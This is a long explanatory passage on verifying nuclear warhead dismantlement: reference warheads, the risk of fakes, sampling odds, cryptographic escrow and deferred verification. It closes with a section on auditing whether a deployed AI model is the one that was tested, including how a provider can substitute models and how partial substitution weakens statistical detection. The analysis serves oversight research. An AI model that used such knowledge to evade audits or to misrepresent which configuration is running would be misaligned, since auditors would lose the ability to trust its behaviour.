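The usual proposal is to take the reference from a weapon in service. Vavrek and colleagues suggest an unannounced visit to a random launch site, where the inspector picks a warhead from a missile on active duty. The argument has four premises:

1. States put real warheads on the missiles they rely on.
2. The inspector chooses at random, and too late for the host to swap the warhead.
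3. Nobody tampers with the chosen warhead before or between measurements.
4. The warheads awaiting dismantlement are of the same type.

The argument for the first premise is that dummies would weaken the host's arsenal, because a missile carrying one is useless in a war. A host with 1,550 deployed warheads would have to replace 775 of them with dummies for a single random pick to have an even chance of being a dummy. *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) makes the more cautious assumption that some of the devices at deployment sites would be working weapons.

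However, a host may be willing to cheat even if the inspector is unlikely to pick a fake. Marleau and colleagues point out that a treaty partner could suspect the host of installing a fake in advance for the inspector to pick. Suppose 5 percent of the deployed warheads are identical dummies. The host will know which warhead the inspector took. If it is a dummy, the host can submit copies of it for dismantlement for the rest of the treaty. If it is real, the host can submit real warheads, and nobody will notice that it planned to cheat. The host gives up the use of about 78 deployed weapons, but runs little risk of exposure because the inspector picks only once. This gamble would suit a state with more warheads than it needs, and such a state is also likely to be the one dismantling some.

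The second premise depends on inspectors' access to the missiles. The host runs the base and its crew needs time to remove a warhead, so inspectors would have to watch the missile from the moment they name it. The host may also have good reasons to exclude some weapons, such as those on submarines at sea. If it can choose which missiles are available, inspectors learn nothing about the excluded ones from a random draw.

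The reference may have to stay in custody for the whole treaty, while an ordinary item needs protection only until the host destroys it. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that someone swapped the reference unnoticed, the chance over ten years would be nearly 10 percent. The parties would also have to agree on the seals and cameras. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the United States and Britain practised such negotiations in 2010 and 2011, playing two fictional countries. They had to agree on the measuring and custody equipment before they could agree on how to use it.

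Custody is harder still if the method measures bare pits, because the reference must then be a pit too, and the host could swap it while taking the chosen warhead apart. A template of the whole warhead can't show whether the pit was swapped, because removing the surrounding layers changes the radiation signature. The *Interim Technical Report* therefore says that component templates need their own vetting. Kane and colleagues suggest a partial way to link the pit to the warhead. A gamma detector with a narrow field of view could measure the size of the plutonium part inside the intact weapon, and an information barrier could check that the part removed is the same size.

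### Weapons that were never on a missile

The fourth premise fails for much of the stockpile. A warhead from a long-range missile can't serve as the reference for a short-range weapon of a different design, because even a genuine short-range weapon would fail the comparison. The inspector could pick a reference from the short-range weapons in a depot, but the host doesn't rely on stored weapons being ready to fire, so it would lose less by putting dummies there than on deployed missiles. Types that left service years ago have no deployed examples.

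The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), a group of more than 25 states, has had to allow for this variety. A talk on its work, *NPT PrepCom 2018 Side Event* (2018), describes a framework of 14 steps from deployment to the disposal of a weapon's components. Dismantlement can start at any step, and the starting point determines how many and what kinds of checks are still possible. A warhead that enters from storage lacks the evidence that deployment would have provided. Hiroshima for Peace quotes a scenario about storing a warhead from a road-mobile intercontinental missile. In that case, inspectors could in principle have that evidence.

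The Partnership has also tested measurements that need no reference warhead. According to IPNDV's *Phase II Summary Report*, in September 2019 experts in Mol, Belgium, investigated ways to verify the presence or absence of special nuclear material. That December, Canadian Nuclear Laboratories demonstrated muon tomography for the same purpose. This technique uses penetrating particles from cosmic rays to image dense objects. These methods avoid the problem of a false reference, but they can't establish that the material is a weapon. They would be more useful for confirming that a container is empty.

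Even the warheads on missiles may come in several versions. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) describes a demonstration at the Pantex plant in which three kinds of instrument clearly distinguished different weapons and components, but identifying an individual weapon was very difficult. This suits templates, because one reference can represent a whole type. But Tewell adds that it takes a large population of like and unlike items to show how tight the tolerance can be, and an inspector with one reference doesn't have that. If an item fails and the host says it is a legitimate variant, she needs a second reference for that variant, with its own evidence of authenticity.

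### The Sandia panel's objections

On 3 September 2014, specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control met at Sandia's Albuquerque laboratory for a tabletop exercise on the Princeton protocol. One of them, Duncan MacArthur of Los Alamos National Laboratory, had already taken part in an exercise in which the Princeton researchers invited others to look for weaknesses.

The panel understood the Princeton researchers to consider the reference optional because comparing many objects, with some evidence of where they came from, would give the inspector some confidence. Marleau and colleagues report that the panel disagreed. It saw no alternative to an authenticated warhead that the inspector could choose to measure, and it held that this warhead had to be present at every confirmation measurement.

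The panel also considered letting the inspector bring an object that ought to fail, to prove that a real measurement was taking place. If she placed it in front of a preloaded detector, the total at each position would be

N_max − N_ref + N_own

where N_own is the count that her object produces on its own. If the reference were an empty container, N_ref would equal N_max and she would see only the shadow of her own object. But if the reference were genuine, she could subtract N_own, which she knows, and recover the secret N_ref. The check that exposes an empty reference would therefore also expose the design of a real warhead. Marleau and colleagues recognise this leak and leave it for further research. A preload made for an unclassified object would be safe to use, but the result would then show only that the equipment works.

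### Three picks instead of one

The panel's more promising idea for choosing the reference was to have the inspector pick several warheads from a large deployed force, such as a missile field, and compare them with one another. Marleau and colleagues expected the inspector's confidence to grow with the number of warheads and measurements, but left the calculation to later work.

Suppose that a tenth of the deployed warheads are fakes, all identical, and that the comparison makes no errors. A single random pick is fake with probability 0.1, while three independent picks are all fake with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. All three are genuine with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. In the remaining 27 percent of cases, the picks don't match and the host has to explain why.

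When all three match, the chance that they are false is

f³ / [f³ + (1 − f)³]

where f is the share of fakes in the deployed force.

| Share of fakes | All three genuine | All three false | Mixed | Chance that a matching set is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 0.1% | 27.0% | 0.14% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 2.7% | 63.0% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75.0% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 72.9% | 27.0% | 99.9% |

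Picking three warheads is a great improvement if most deployed warheads are real. It also makes faking 5 percent of the force riskier, because the three would then include both real and fake warheads about 14 percent of the time. But a match only shows that the picks probably belong to the majority. If half the force is fake, the inspector can't tell from three matching picks which half they came from, and if nearly all of it is fake, the matching picks are probably fake too. She still needs the first premise, in the stronger form that most deployed weapons are real.

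The figure of 0.001 also assumes that the picks are independent. Suppose the force is spread evenly over ten bases and all the fakes are at one of them. If the inspector chooses one base at random and takes all three warheads there, the chance that all three are false is 10 percent, a hundred times higher. She would also never see a mixed set, so the host would run no risk of exposure. Taking three warheads from a single missile has the same drawback. To avoid it, she has to draw each warhead separately at random from the whole force.

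Independence can also fail after the draw. If the host stores the three warheads together and there is a 2 percent chance that it can replace all of them unnoticed, the chance of three false references is at least 2 percent, however carefully the inspector picked them. Storing them separately under separate seals would reduce this risk. Philippe and colleagues allow for more than one reference in the Princeton protocol. Having several would also give the parties a spare if custody of one lapsed.

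### Testing the reference itself

The parties could test the reference's attributes instead of relying only on where it came from. Tewell lists this as one possible way to establish a template. Each reference needs to be tested only once, so the parties could take longer and more varied measurements than would be practical for every item.

Kane and colleagues, most of them at Brookhaven National Laboratory, propose one such measurement, which looks for high explosive as well as plutonium. Plutonium-240 emits neutrons when its nuclei split spontaneously, and a detector about a metre away can measure their energies by timing their flight. Oxygen, nitrogen and carbon in the explosive remove neutrons at particular energies. The energy spectrum could also reveal whether the neutrons came from plutonium or from californium-252, which a forger might use to imitate plutonium. The group built a system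 and tested it with a californium source and materials that stood in for explosive. They report that the system can distinguish plutonium metal from plutonium oxide.

Such tests would make it more expensive to place dummies on missiles. If a dummy needs several kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium surrounded by explosive, the host saves only the work of making a finished weapon. A good enough fake could still pass, as with any attribute test. The neutron spectrum also contains secret design data, so the parties would need an information barrier, though far less often than if they tested every item this way.

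The host could also offer the reference's production and maintenance records. Weapon plants rely on their knowledge of an object's history when they use templates themselves. At Pantex, a detector in a hallway recorded weapons and parts as they passed at about four miles an hour, and the operators used one signature of each type as the standard for the rest. *Automated Template Matching Method for NMIS at the Y-12 National Security Complex*, by Mullens, Mattingly and colleagues, describes a system at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee that compares highly enriched uranium components with a stored library of signatures. A plant can know what its standards are because it handled the objects, but an inspector who received the same library would have to trust the host's account of what the signatures came from.

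Cryptography could make it harder for the host to change its records of a warhead's history. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* proposes tracking warheads with commitments, cryptographic values that fix a record without revealing it. If the host committed to its records years before the inspector picked a reference warhead, it couldn't invent a history for that warhead afterwards. But a commitment only proves that the record hasn't changed since the host made it. A host that already planned to install a fake could have committed to a false record.

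The template can also be built from many stored items. Kane and colleagues suggest deriving it statistically from depot weapons that look identical and that the host has declared to be of one type. The *Interim Technical Report* describes a smaller version for gamma spectra. The inspector selects three to five items, and a computer checks that their spectra agree and don't come from empty containers. The computer then stores the average spectrum as the template, without showing the data to either side.

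Averaging reduces noise and the effect of small differences between warheads, but agreement among the items is weak evidence that they are genuine. In a depot, the host could make every item the same fake, a case beyond the last row of the table. The check for empty containers rules out only the crudest version of this. Agreement is more informative among warheads from active missiles, where a large share of fakes would deprive the host of much of its deterrent. Attribute tests on several independently chosen missile warheads therefore seem the best of these combinations, but they cannot be used for types that are no longer deployed.

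### Storing and reusing a template

Once the parties have accepted a reference, they have to preserve either the object or a record of its signature. The Princeton protocol depends on the object, so the parties do not have to store a secret signature, but they do have to guard a live warhead and bring it to every inspection. The *Interim Technical Report* describes the alternative of keeping the spectra on removable disks in a tamper-proof store with two locks, so that neither side can enter alone. Earlier treaties used a similar arrangement for radiation detectors.

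A stored signature creates a long-term risk for the host, because the disks would hold secret data, possibly throughout dismantlement. The signature can also become outdated, because a warhead's americium lines grow stronger as its plutonium ages. After ten years, nearly 40 percent of the plutonium-241 that produces the americium has decayed. A genuine warhead may then no longer match its own template unless the computer corrects for age or the parties accept a wider tolerance, and a wider tolerance would also help a forger.

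*Punched-Out!!* (Barak, Glaser and colleagues, 2018) proposes storing the template on a punched card. Its example is the gamma spectrum of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, sorted into 12 energy bins. The card holds 512 bits: 288 for the counts in the bins, 208 for a random number and 16 for a checksum that detects reading errors.

1. The host measures the spectrum and punches the card in private.
2. The parties place a mask over the card that leaves only a few agreed positions visible, and check those.
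3. A reader calculates a hash of the whole card and displays it publicly.
4. The information barrier compares a trusted reference warhead with the card. If the warhead passes, the parties accept the card and its hash.
5. Before each later inspection, the reader calculates the hash again. If it is the same, the barrier compares the new item with the card.

The hash is a commitment to the template. The host can't find a different card with the same hash, so the inspector can detect a substitution by comparing 128 characters. The random number prevents her from finding the spectrum by hashing likely guesses until one matches, because she would also have to guess which of about 4 × 10⁶² random numbers the host used.

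The parties can decide how much to reveal by choosing the mask. The most restrictive mask shows that every bin contains fewer than 262,144 counts and reveals the last binary digit of each count. The counts in the example add up to exactly 262,144, so the upper limit reveals almost nothing. As trust grows, the parties could switch to masks that confirm tighter upper limits, or that reveal the full count in one energy bin so the inspector can check the calibration.

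The card partly answers the Sandia panel's 2014 question of whether a present-day item could be matched with the reference as it was when it entered the treaty. After step 4, the parties no longer need to guard the reference warhead and could even dismantle it. But the method works only with an information barrier, so the inspector has to trust the detector, the card reader and the computer. It also can't correct for a false reference, which would validate a false card.

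A dishonest host could also try to make both a genuine reference and a fake pass by punching a card with counts halfway between theirs. Kütt and Glaser's information barrier, which uses the same number of energy bins, rejected items with a χ² above 100. Suppose a fake would score about 212 against an honest card, of which 12 comes from random noise. The other 200 grows with the square of the difference in counts, so halving the difference cuts it to 50. Both the fake and the genuine reference would then score about 62 against the halfway card and pass. A stricter limit of 40 for the reference in step 4 would usually expose the trick, since a genuine warhead should score only about 12 against an honest, newly made card.

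## From one confirmed warhead to a whole stockpile

A successful comparison with a genuine reference tells the inspector that one container held one warhead. A treaty that limits a state's whole arsenal would start from a baseline declaration, the state's initial statement of how many warheads it has and where they are. The declaration is correct if every entry corresponds to a real warhead in the stated place, and complete if no warhead is missing from it. (In a zero-knowledge proof, completeness means something else, namely that genuine items pass.)

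A test can show that a single item is a warhead. By testing a sample, the inspector can also estimate how much of the host's list of warheads is correct. She can't show that the list is complete, however many items she tests, because she can only test what the host has put on it.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose the host declares 1,000 warheads, 20 of which are fakes, and the inspector tests 100 items chosen at random. If the test makes no errors, she misses the fraud only when all 100 come from the 980 genuine items. The chance of this is

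C(980,100) / C(1000,100) ≈ 0.12

so she finds at least one fake with a probability of about 0.88. Her chances depend heavily on the number of fakes.

| Fakes among 1,000 items | Chance that 100 tests find at least one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 5 | 41% | 450 |
| 20 | 88% | 138 |
| 50 | 99.6% | 57 |

Measurement errors matter less than the size of the sample. If each fake has a 10 percent chance of passing its test, the probability of detecting at least one falls only from 0.88 to about 0.85. But at an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, there is a 12 percent chance that at least one of 100 genuine items fails, so the parties would need a rule for retesting. Time may be the tighter limit, because in Vavrek and colleagues' worst case for their gamma method, comparing one item with the reference takes about 30 hours, and 100 comparisons would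 take four months of continuous measurement.

The inspector also has to choose her sample after the host has fixed the list, and the items must then stay where they are. Otherwise, as she visited one depot after another, the host could truck the same real warheads ahead of her. Tags on each item or a freeze on movements would prevent this.

Suppose the host has 1,200 warheads and lists 1,000 of them, all genuine. The inspector's 100 tests will find nothing wrong, and neither would testing all 1,000. The formula doesn't account for the 200 unlisted warheads.

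Putting 20 fakes on the list helps a host only if it also keeps 20 real warheads off it. The host could declare 980 warheads and build no fakes, unless it has promised to destroy a fixed number or the other side already has a good idea of the total. Good item tests therefore stop a host from passing off fakes but not from leaving real warheads off the list, which is easier.

### A sealed list of sites

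States have been reluctant to make baseline declarations. A full list of weapons and their locations can also serve as a list of targets, and a state that hands it over can't take it back if the talks fail. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that the state commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it piece by piece. The paper works through the case of North Korea, from which the United States has sought a detailed declaration.

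The escrow uses a grid of points on a map of the country, spaced one minute of latitude and longitude (roughly a mile) apart. That gives 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points. For each point, the host records what is there, or that nothing is there, and hashes the entry. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single value remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final value is its root. The host publishes only the root, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper.

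To open one entry, the host shows its contents and one neighbouring hash from each of the tree's 18 levels. The inspector recalculates the root from these and compares it with the published value. If they match, the entry was in the original declaration, and she has learned nothing about the other entries. Each entry also contains a random number from the host, so she can't test guesses against the hashes. A second random number, from the inspecting side, proves that the host didn't prepare the entry before receiving that number.

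An entry can have layers. The outer layer might give the facility's type and status, along with a hash of an inner layer that lists the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of plutonium and uranium. The host could open the outer layer during negotiations and the inner one just before an inspection.

In the scenario Philippe and colleagues describe, North Korea first freezes production and agrees not to move anything between sites. Inspectors then visit the opened sites and compare what they find with the entries. They would learn most by picking the sites at random, but North Korea might prefer to begin with sites that are already known. Accurate entries for those sites would then be weaker evidence about the rest, since North Korea would have little reason to lie about sites the other side already knows about.

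The grid also allows a limited test of completeness. Because the host has committed to a statement about every point, the United States can name the coordinates of a suspicious site and ask for that entry. If the site is in the escrow, inspectors can visit it later. If the entry is marked empty, the host has to accept a special inspection. This possibility gives the host a reason to list everything at the start.

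If the host has left five sites out, challenging 1,000 grid points at random would find one of them only about 3 percent of the time. The United States would therefore have to use intelligence to pick the points, and the host would learn from each challenge which places were under suspicion.

Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, had earlier suggested a similar escrow for warhead inventories. The host would open the entries for one site, and inspectors would check that the number of warheads there matched the entries, without tagging each warhead. They also argued that states should commit before any treaty requires it, because old records could later help show where a particular warhead came from.

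### A passport for each warhead

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* proposes following individual warheads instead of sites. Each warhead has a "passport", to which the host adds an entry whenever something happens to the warhead. An entry has 11 fields:

- the time, the place and the warhead's status;
- identification codes for the second stage and for two parts that need regular replacement, the tritium bottles and the batteries;
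- the operation, such as transport or repair, and the people responsible;
- a flag for exceptional events, and the reason for any exception;
- the hash of the previous entry.

The host sends the other state a commitment to each new entry but keeps the entry itself. It also sends a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that the recipient can check without further exchange. The proof shows that the new entry follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules. For example, the time must be later, the place must be on an agreed list, and a journey must take a plausible time for its route. On the American side, two people must sign for a change of custody.

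The commitments reveal nothing about which warhead they belong to. At agreed intervals, each side can pick some of the other's commitments and ask to see particular fields. In the paper's example, Russia asks for the place and operation in one American entry and learns that it records maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas. The opened hash field links this entry to an earlier one. Although the earlier entry is still unopened, Russia can infer from the rules that the warhead was already inactive and at Pantex when the United States made that entry.

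The rules also have to allow for accidents. If a blizzard delays a Russian train by 24 hours on a journey that should take 72 to 80, Russia can't prove that the entry follows the rules. Instead, it proves that it has marked the entry as an exception and reveals the explanation. The United States can accept the explanation or take the matter to a joint commission.

The designers tested their software on 151 sample cases. A computer with 64 gigabytes of memory took about 37 minutes to prepare each proof, including some preliminary calculation, but checking one took less than 25 milliseconds. They estimate that storing 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would take only 22.3 gigabytes. Preparing the proofs is the larger burden, because at that rate the two states would need about 260 such computers running day and night. Much of the computation comes from using an American and a Russian hash function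 together, because each side distrusts the other's standard. A newer function designed for such proofs would need over 100 times fewer steps than the American one alone.

The proofs establish that the host's records obey the rules, but not that the records are true. A host could invent a warhead with a plausible history of storage and maintenance, and every proof would still be valid. A warhead that the host leaves out of the records produces no commitments. The parties also create shared parameters before they start. With this type of proof, anyone who kept the random numbers used to create those parameters could forge proofs of false statements.

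To ensure that the records are true, the proposal relies on the databases that the United States and Russia already use to manage their weapons. Its designers argue that both states have to keep these accurate, because errors could lead to a lost or stolen warhead, and foreign intelligence might expose inconsistencies. This is a good argument that a host wouldn't fill its main database with errors, but a weaker one that it wouldn't keep an accurate database for its own use and omit a few hundred warheads from the records it sends to the treaty system.

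Hiding the size of the arsenal also conflicts with checking that the list is complete. According to the paper, the commitments hide even the number of warheads. But the two sides exchange commitments to all the initial records, and if each warhead has its own commitment, anyone can count them. A host could add dummy records to disguise the number, but the inspector would then have to find out which were dummies.

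The paper says a treaty would still need inspectors on site, although its abstract presents the system as a way to avoid intrusive inspections. Inspectors would have to confirm that an opened entry matches an object in the stated place and, if the treaty requires it, that the object is a warhead. The commitments would make inspections more informative, because the host couldn't rewrite its records after learning which site the inspectors had chosen.

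### What could reveal a missing warhead

Production records offer one check on completeness. Inspectors could add up all the plutonium and highly enriched uranium a state has ever made, subtract what it has used or lost, and compare the result with what they find. *Deferred Verification* (2017), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), shows how imprecise this can be. The United States measured 95.4 tonnes of plutonium, 2.4 tonnes less than its records implied. Those 2.4 tonnes would be enough for 600 warheads at 4 kilograms each. In Britain, an audit instead found 0.22 tonnes more highly enriched uranium than the records showed.

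Such gaps can arise without anyone hiding material, because early record-keeping was poor and nobody can measure the plutonium in old waste accurately. But a state could hide a few hundred warheads within this margin. Nuclear archaeology, which looks for evidence of past production at old plants, may narrow the margin.

Inspectors have succeeded with smaller programmes. South Africa made about 990 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and dismantled its weapons before it opened its facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1991. Two years later the agency found the declared amount consistent with the production records, but it did not conclude until 2010 that no nuclear material in the country remained undeclared. Canada had separated about 17 kilograms of plutonium and made another 250 kilograms in fuel for the United States. It gave the agency more than 300,000 pages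 of documents, and the agency reached the same conclusion there in 2005. Both governments cooperated fully, but some questions about the South African programme may still be open. The unexplained American plutonium alone weighs more than twice as much as all of South Africa's highly enriched uranium.

Intelligence can point to sites missing from the list, but satellites can't tell a nuclear weapon from a conventional one, and human sources can be mistaken or deceived. Intelligence is most useful when combined with dated records. If a satellite photographs a guarded convoy leaving a depot and the host's opened entries for that day record no transport, the host has a discrepancy to explain. A false history also becomes harder to maintain over the years, because each new entry has to agree with the earlier ones and with whatever the other side has observed. This works best for warheads that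 move, because one that sits in an undeclared bunker for ten years may leave no trace.

### Waiting until the material is no longer secret

Pavel Podvig, a researcher at UNIDIR, and his colleagues go further and conclude that if completeness depends mainly on fissile material, inspectors could account for the material instead of inspecting the warheads.

Deferred verification is a proposal to divide a state's nuclear complex into two segments. The closed segment contains the weapons, their components and any other material the state wants to keep secret. The open segment contains everything else, including every plant that could make plutonium or highly enriched uranium. UNIDIR describes the following procedure.

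1. The host declares exactly how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium the closed segment contains.
2. A treaty bans new production for weapons, and the host may not add any material to the closed segment.
3. When the host gives up weapons, it dismantles them in private and converts the metal into a form that is no longer secret.
4. Inspectors measure the material as it leaves the closed segment.
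5. Once the closed segment is empty, inspectors enter it and check that everything they measured adds up to the original declaration.

The host should be able to declare an exact total because it probably knows the plutonium content of each weapon to the gram. The uncertain amounts, such as plutonium in waste, are all in the open segment. Declaring a single total also protects the design. For example, the United States has published a combined figure of 67.7 tonnes for the plutonium in its active weapons and in the weapons and components at Pantex. This figure doesn't reveal how much any one weapon contains.

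Under this scheme, inspectors weigh plutonium instead of counting warheads, so a host gains nothing by presenting fakes. The inspectors don't need a reference warhead, an information barrier or access to the dismantlement hall. UNIDIR points out that the usual methods couldn't supply the plutonium masses this scheme requires. An attribute test shows only that the mass exceeds some threshold, and a template comparison gives a mass only if the inspectors know how much plutonium is in the reference.

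Suppose a host has 61 tonnes of plutonium in the closed segment but declares 60. Inspectors will notice nothing while the host releases the 60 tonnes, which could take decades. The extra tonne becomes a problem for the host only when inspectors enter the closed segment, because the host must have moved it elsewhere by then. The scheme therefore postpones the search for hidden material to the end. This delay poses little risk at first because an extra tonne adds little to the host's power while it legally keeps thousands of weapons, but the tonne would matter enormously if everyone else had disarmed.

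UNIDIR accepts that nobody could reach the necessary confidence today. It expects the checks to take decades in the largest programmes and to depend on the host's openness as well as on measurement. It acknowledges that states would be tempted to put as much material as possible into the closed segment before declaring the total. *Deferred Verification* (Glaser and Patton, 2018) describes that segment as a place that inspectors never enter, but UNIDIR says inspectors may need some access to confirm that it contains no production plants.

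In *Watch Them Go*, Podvig and Snyder (2019) apply the same principle to the end of the process, proposing a way to eliminate weapons and fissile material that doesn't require access to classified information.

### Checking that a place is empty

A treaty could also have inspectors confirm that a site has no nuclear weapons. If the host is honest, there is nothing secret to measure.

In peacetime, the United States and Russia store their shorter-range nuclear weapons near the aircraft or missiles that would carry them. UNIDIR's *Lock Them Up* (2017) suggests moving these weapons to distant central depots and having inspectors visit the bases to confirm that they are gone. Neither side would have to say how many it had or let anyone into the depots. In 2023, the United States was thought to have about 100 bombs at six air bases in Europe, and Russia about 1,800 shorter-range warheads.

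*Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes a trial of such an inspection on 8 March 2023 at a former air defence site in Switzerland. The organisers wrote a model protocol based on the procedures of New START and an earlier treaty on conventional forces. According to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Partners with UNIDIR on Menzingen Verification Experiment*, satellite images helped check that nobody removed anything while the inspectors travelled to the site. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023) reports the neutron and gamma measurements that the team used to confirm that selected objects were not nuclear.

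The trial is good evidence that inspectors can carry out these procedures at a real military site. But it took place in a country without nuclear weapons, with a host that wanted it to succeed. It also tested a much narrower claim than completeness. An empty vault at a known base shows that the weapons aren't there that day, but they could be at an undeclared site or be brought back the following week.

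Podvig concedes that the removal would be reversible. He replies that the United States and Russia could also have put stored warheads back on missiles under New START, but still considered the treaty worthwhile. He also doubts that they would accept anything more intrusive. When they discussed a freeze on all warheads in 2020, Russia called the American verification proposals unacceptable.

### The case for testing warheads anyway

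Supporters of inspecting individual warheads point to the weapons that New START did not cover. Kowitt and colleagues fear that arsenals may now grow without a treaty, and argue that verified dismantlement would significantly improve global stability. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* also argues that any agreement to reduce entire stockpiles will require monitoring warheads directly.

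Their strongest point is that, in the decades before the closed segment is empty, deferred verification would show that the host had less material but for many years might not show that it had fewer weapons. The American total of 67.7 tonnes is from an account for 2009, and in 2016 the United States had 4,018 warheads in its active stockpile. If each contained 4 kilograms of plutonium, they would need about 16 tonnes. The United States could then hand over three-quarters of the 67.7 tonnes, with inspectors weighing all of it, and still keep all 4,018 warheads. A treaty partner that has agreed to dismantle 1,000 warheads by a certain date will want to know that the other side has done the same.

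Testing the warheads would provide that evidence, but the host could still build new ones if it got the plutonium back after dismantlement. To prevent this, inspectors would have to follow the plutonium into monitored storage and make sure that the host produced no more. Deferred verification already requires both. A treaty could therefore combine the two approaches, with individual tests for the warheads that a state must destroy by a fixed date and material accounting for the rest of the stockpile.

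## Confirming that a deployed AI model is the one that was audited

Auditors of AI models face a problem much like the warhead inspector's. They test a language model before its release, but the public then gets answers from servers that only the company controls. Outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The company also has to keep the model's weights secret. These are the numbers that, together with the code, determine the model's output, and they cost a great deal to produce but almost nothing to copy.

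A provider might serve a different model to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists four substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned version (one trained further), and a quantized version (one with weights rounded to fewer digits). A provider can also introduce errors by accident. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a bug at the AI company Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks, although it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

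### The same weights or the same system

The claim that a deployed model is the audited one needs an exact definition, as Anthropic's release of 1 September 2026 shows. The *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users. An auditor who tested Fable and later confirmed the weights behind a public service would not know whether the service was running Fable or Mythos.

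A model's configuration affects its test results. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, the model handled harmful requests better with safety instructions in the system prompt, the text that the company puts ahead of every user's request. The name "Mythos" does not establish which safeguards were active, because the card describes Mythos in one place as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none.

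Some systems also use more than one set of weights. Fable 5, the previous version, automatically passed certain risky requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On those requests, an honest provider would fail a test that checks for Fable's weights, because Opus 4.8 wrote the answers.

The narrowest claim an auditor could check is that the audited weights produced a reply. A broader claim would add the number format and the sampling rule, which decides how the system picks each word. The broadest would add the system prompt, the filters, the rules for passing requests to other models, and any tools the model can use. Which claim she needs to check depends on what her audit found. A finding that Mythos can't design a novel weapon should hold for any service with the same weights and no better tools,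 because safeguards only remove abilities, but a finding that Fable refuses dangerous requests holds only where the same safeguards are running.

The audit may have used a different configuration from the deployed one. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic's outside evaluators also test different iterations of a model, some trained against harmful behaviour and some not.

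### What carries over from warheads

The provider corresponds to the host and the auditor to the inspector. The other parts of a template comparison also have counterparts, but these differ in important ways.

| In a warhead inspection | For an AI model | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference item | The audited weights and settings | A commitment can fix them, so nobody has to guard an object |
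| Inspected item | The calculation behind one reply | There may be millions a day, and each is over in seconds |
| Hoax | A cheaper, altered or differently configured model | The provider can keep the genuine model as well |
| Instrument | An output test, a repeated calculation, a chip or a proof | The provider usually owns the machine that does the work |

Checking a model's weights avoids several of the difficulties of inspecting warheads because digital copies are exact. Inspectors can compare the hashes of two files without physical measurements or false alarms, whereas genuine warheads differ slightly and their plutonium ages, so the parties have to negotiate a tolerance.

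The reference is also easier to establish for an AI model than for a warhead. A warhead inspector needs independent grounds for believing that her reference is a real weapon, whereas an auditor's reference is whatever she tested, so she only has to be sure that the commitment came from the same files. She can calculate it herself during the audit. If the company calculates it for her on its own computers, she is again relying on the host's word.

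A disadvantage of this exactness is that changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, which doesn't show whether the change was trivial or dangerous. A provider that updates its model every few weeks would need a new commitment each time, and somebody would have to decide whether the old audit still applied.

The hard part is connecting the commitment to the answers that users receive. A host that submits a real warhead for destruction loses that warhead. A provider can keep the audited weights on a disk, show them to any inspector who asks, and answer the public with something else. The evidence therefore has to concern the reply itself. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

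y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the reply, x the prompt, W the weights fixed by the commitment, and r a random seed that the provider did not choose. F is the exact calculation that turns these into text.

### Comparing the replies

An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers can still compare two sets of replies, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the service. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical question about whether both sets come from the same distribution. The test scores how alike two replies are, for instance by counting the positions where their characters agree, and combines the average scores:

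D = k(trusted, trusted) + k(served, served) − 2·k(trusted, served)

Here k is the average similarity between replies drawn from the two sets named. If the same model wrote both sets, replies are as similar across the sets as within them, and D is close to zero.

The test needs no help from the provider, but it is much weaker when the provider substitutes only some replies. If a share ε of the replies comes from the wrong model, D falls to ε² times its full value. With one reply in ten substituted, D is 1 percent as large, and the auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many samples to detect the substitution.

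*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It covered eight model configurations and four sets of questions. One reseller's replies, sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, differed from the official models' replies on both mathematics and science questions. Each test allowed a 5 percent chance of rejecting an honest service, so 32 tests on honest resellers would produce one or two false alarms. According to the paper, a pass does not certify that a service faithfully provides the model it advertises, because the test covers only the samples it used.

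A useful test should also ignore changes that don't matter. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often its audit reacted to different changes. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

| What changed | Estimated share of substituted replies | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, slightly | 4% | 8% |
| Temperature, strongly | 11% | 30% |
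| Temperature, to zero | 30% | 60% |
| Reasoning effort | 14% | 61% |
| The underlying model | 53% | 78% |

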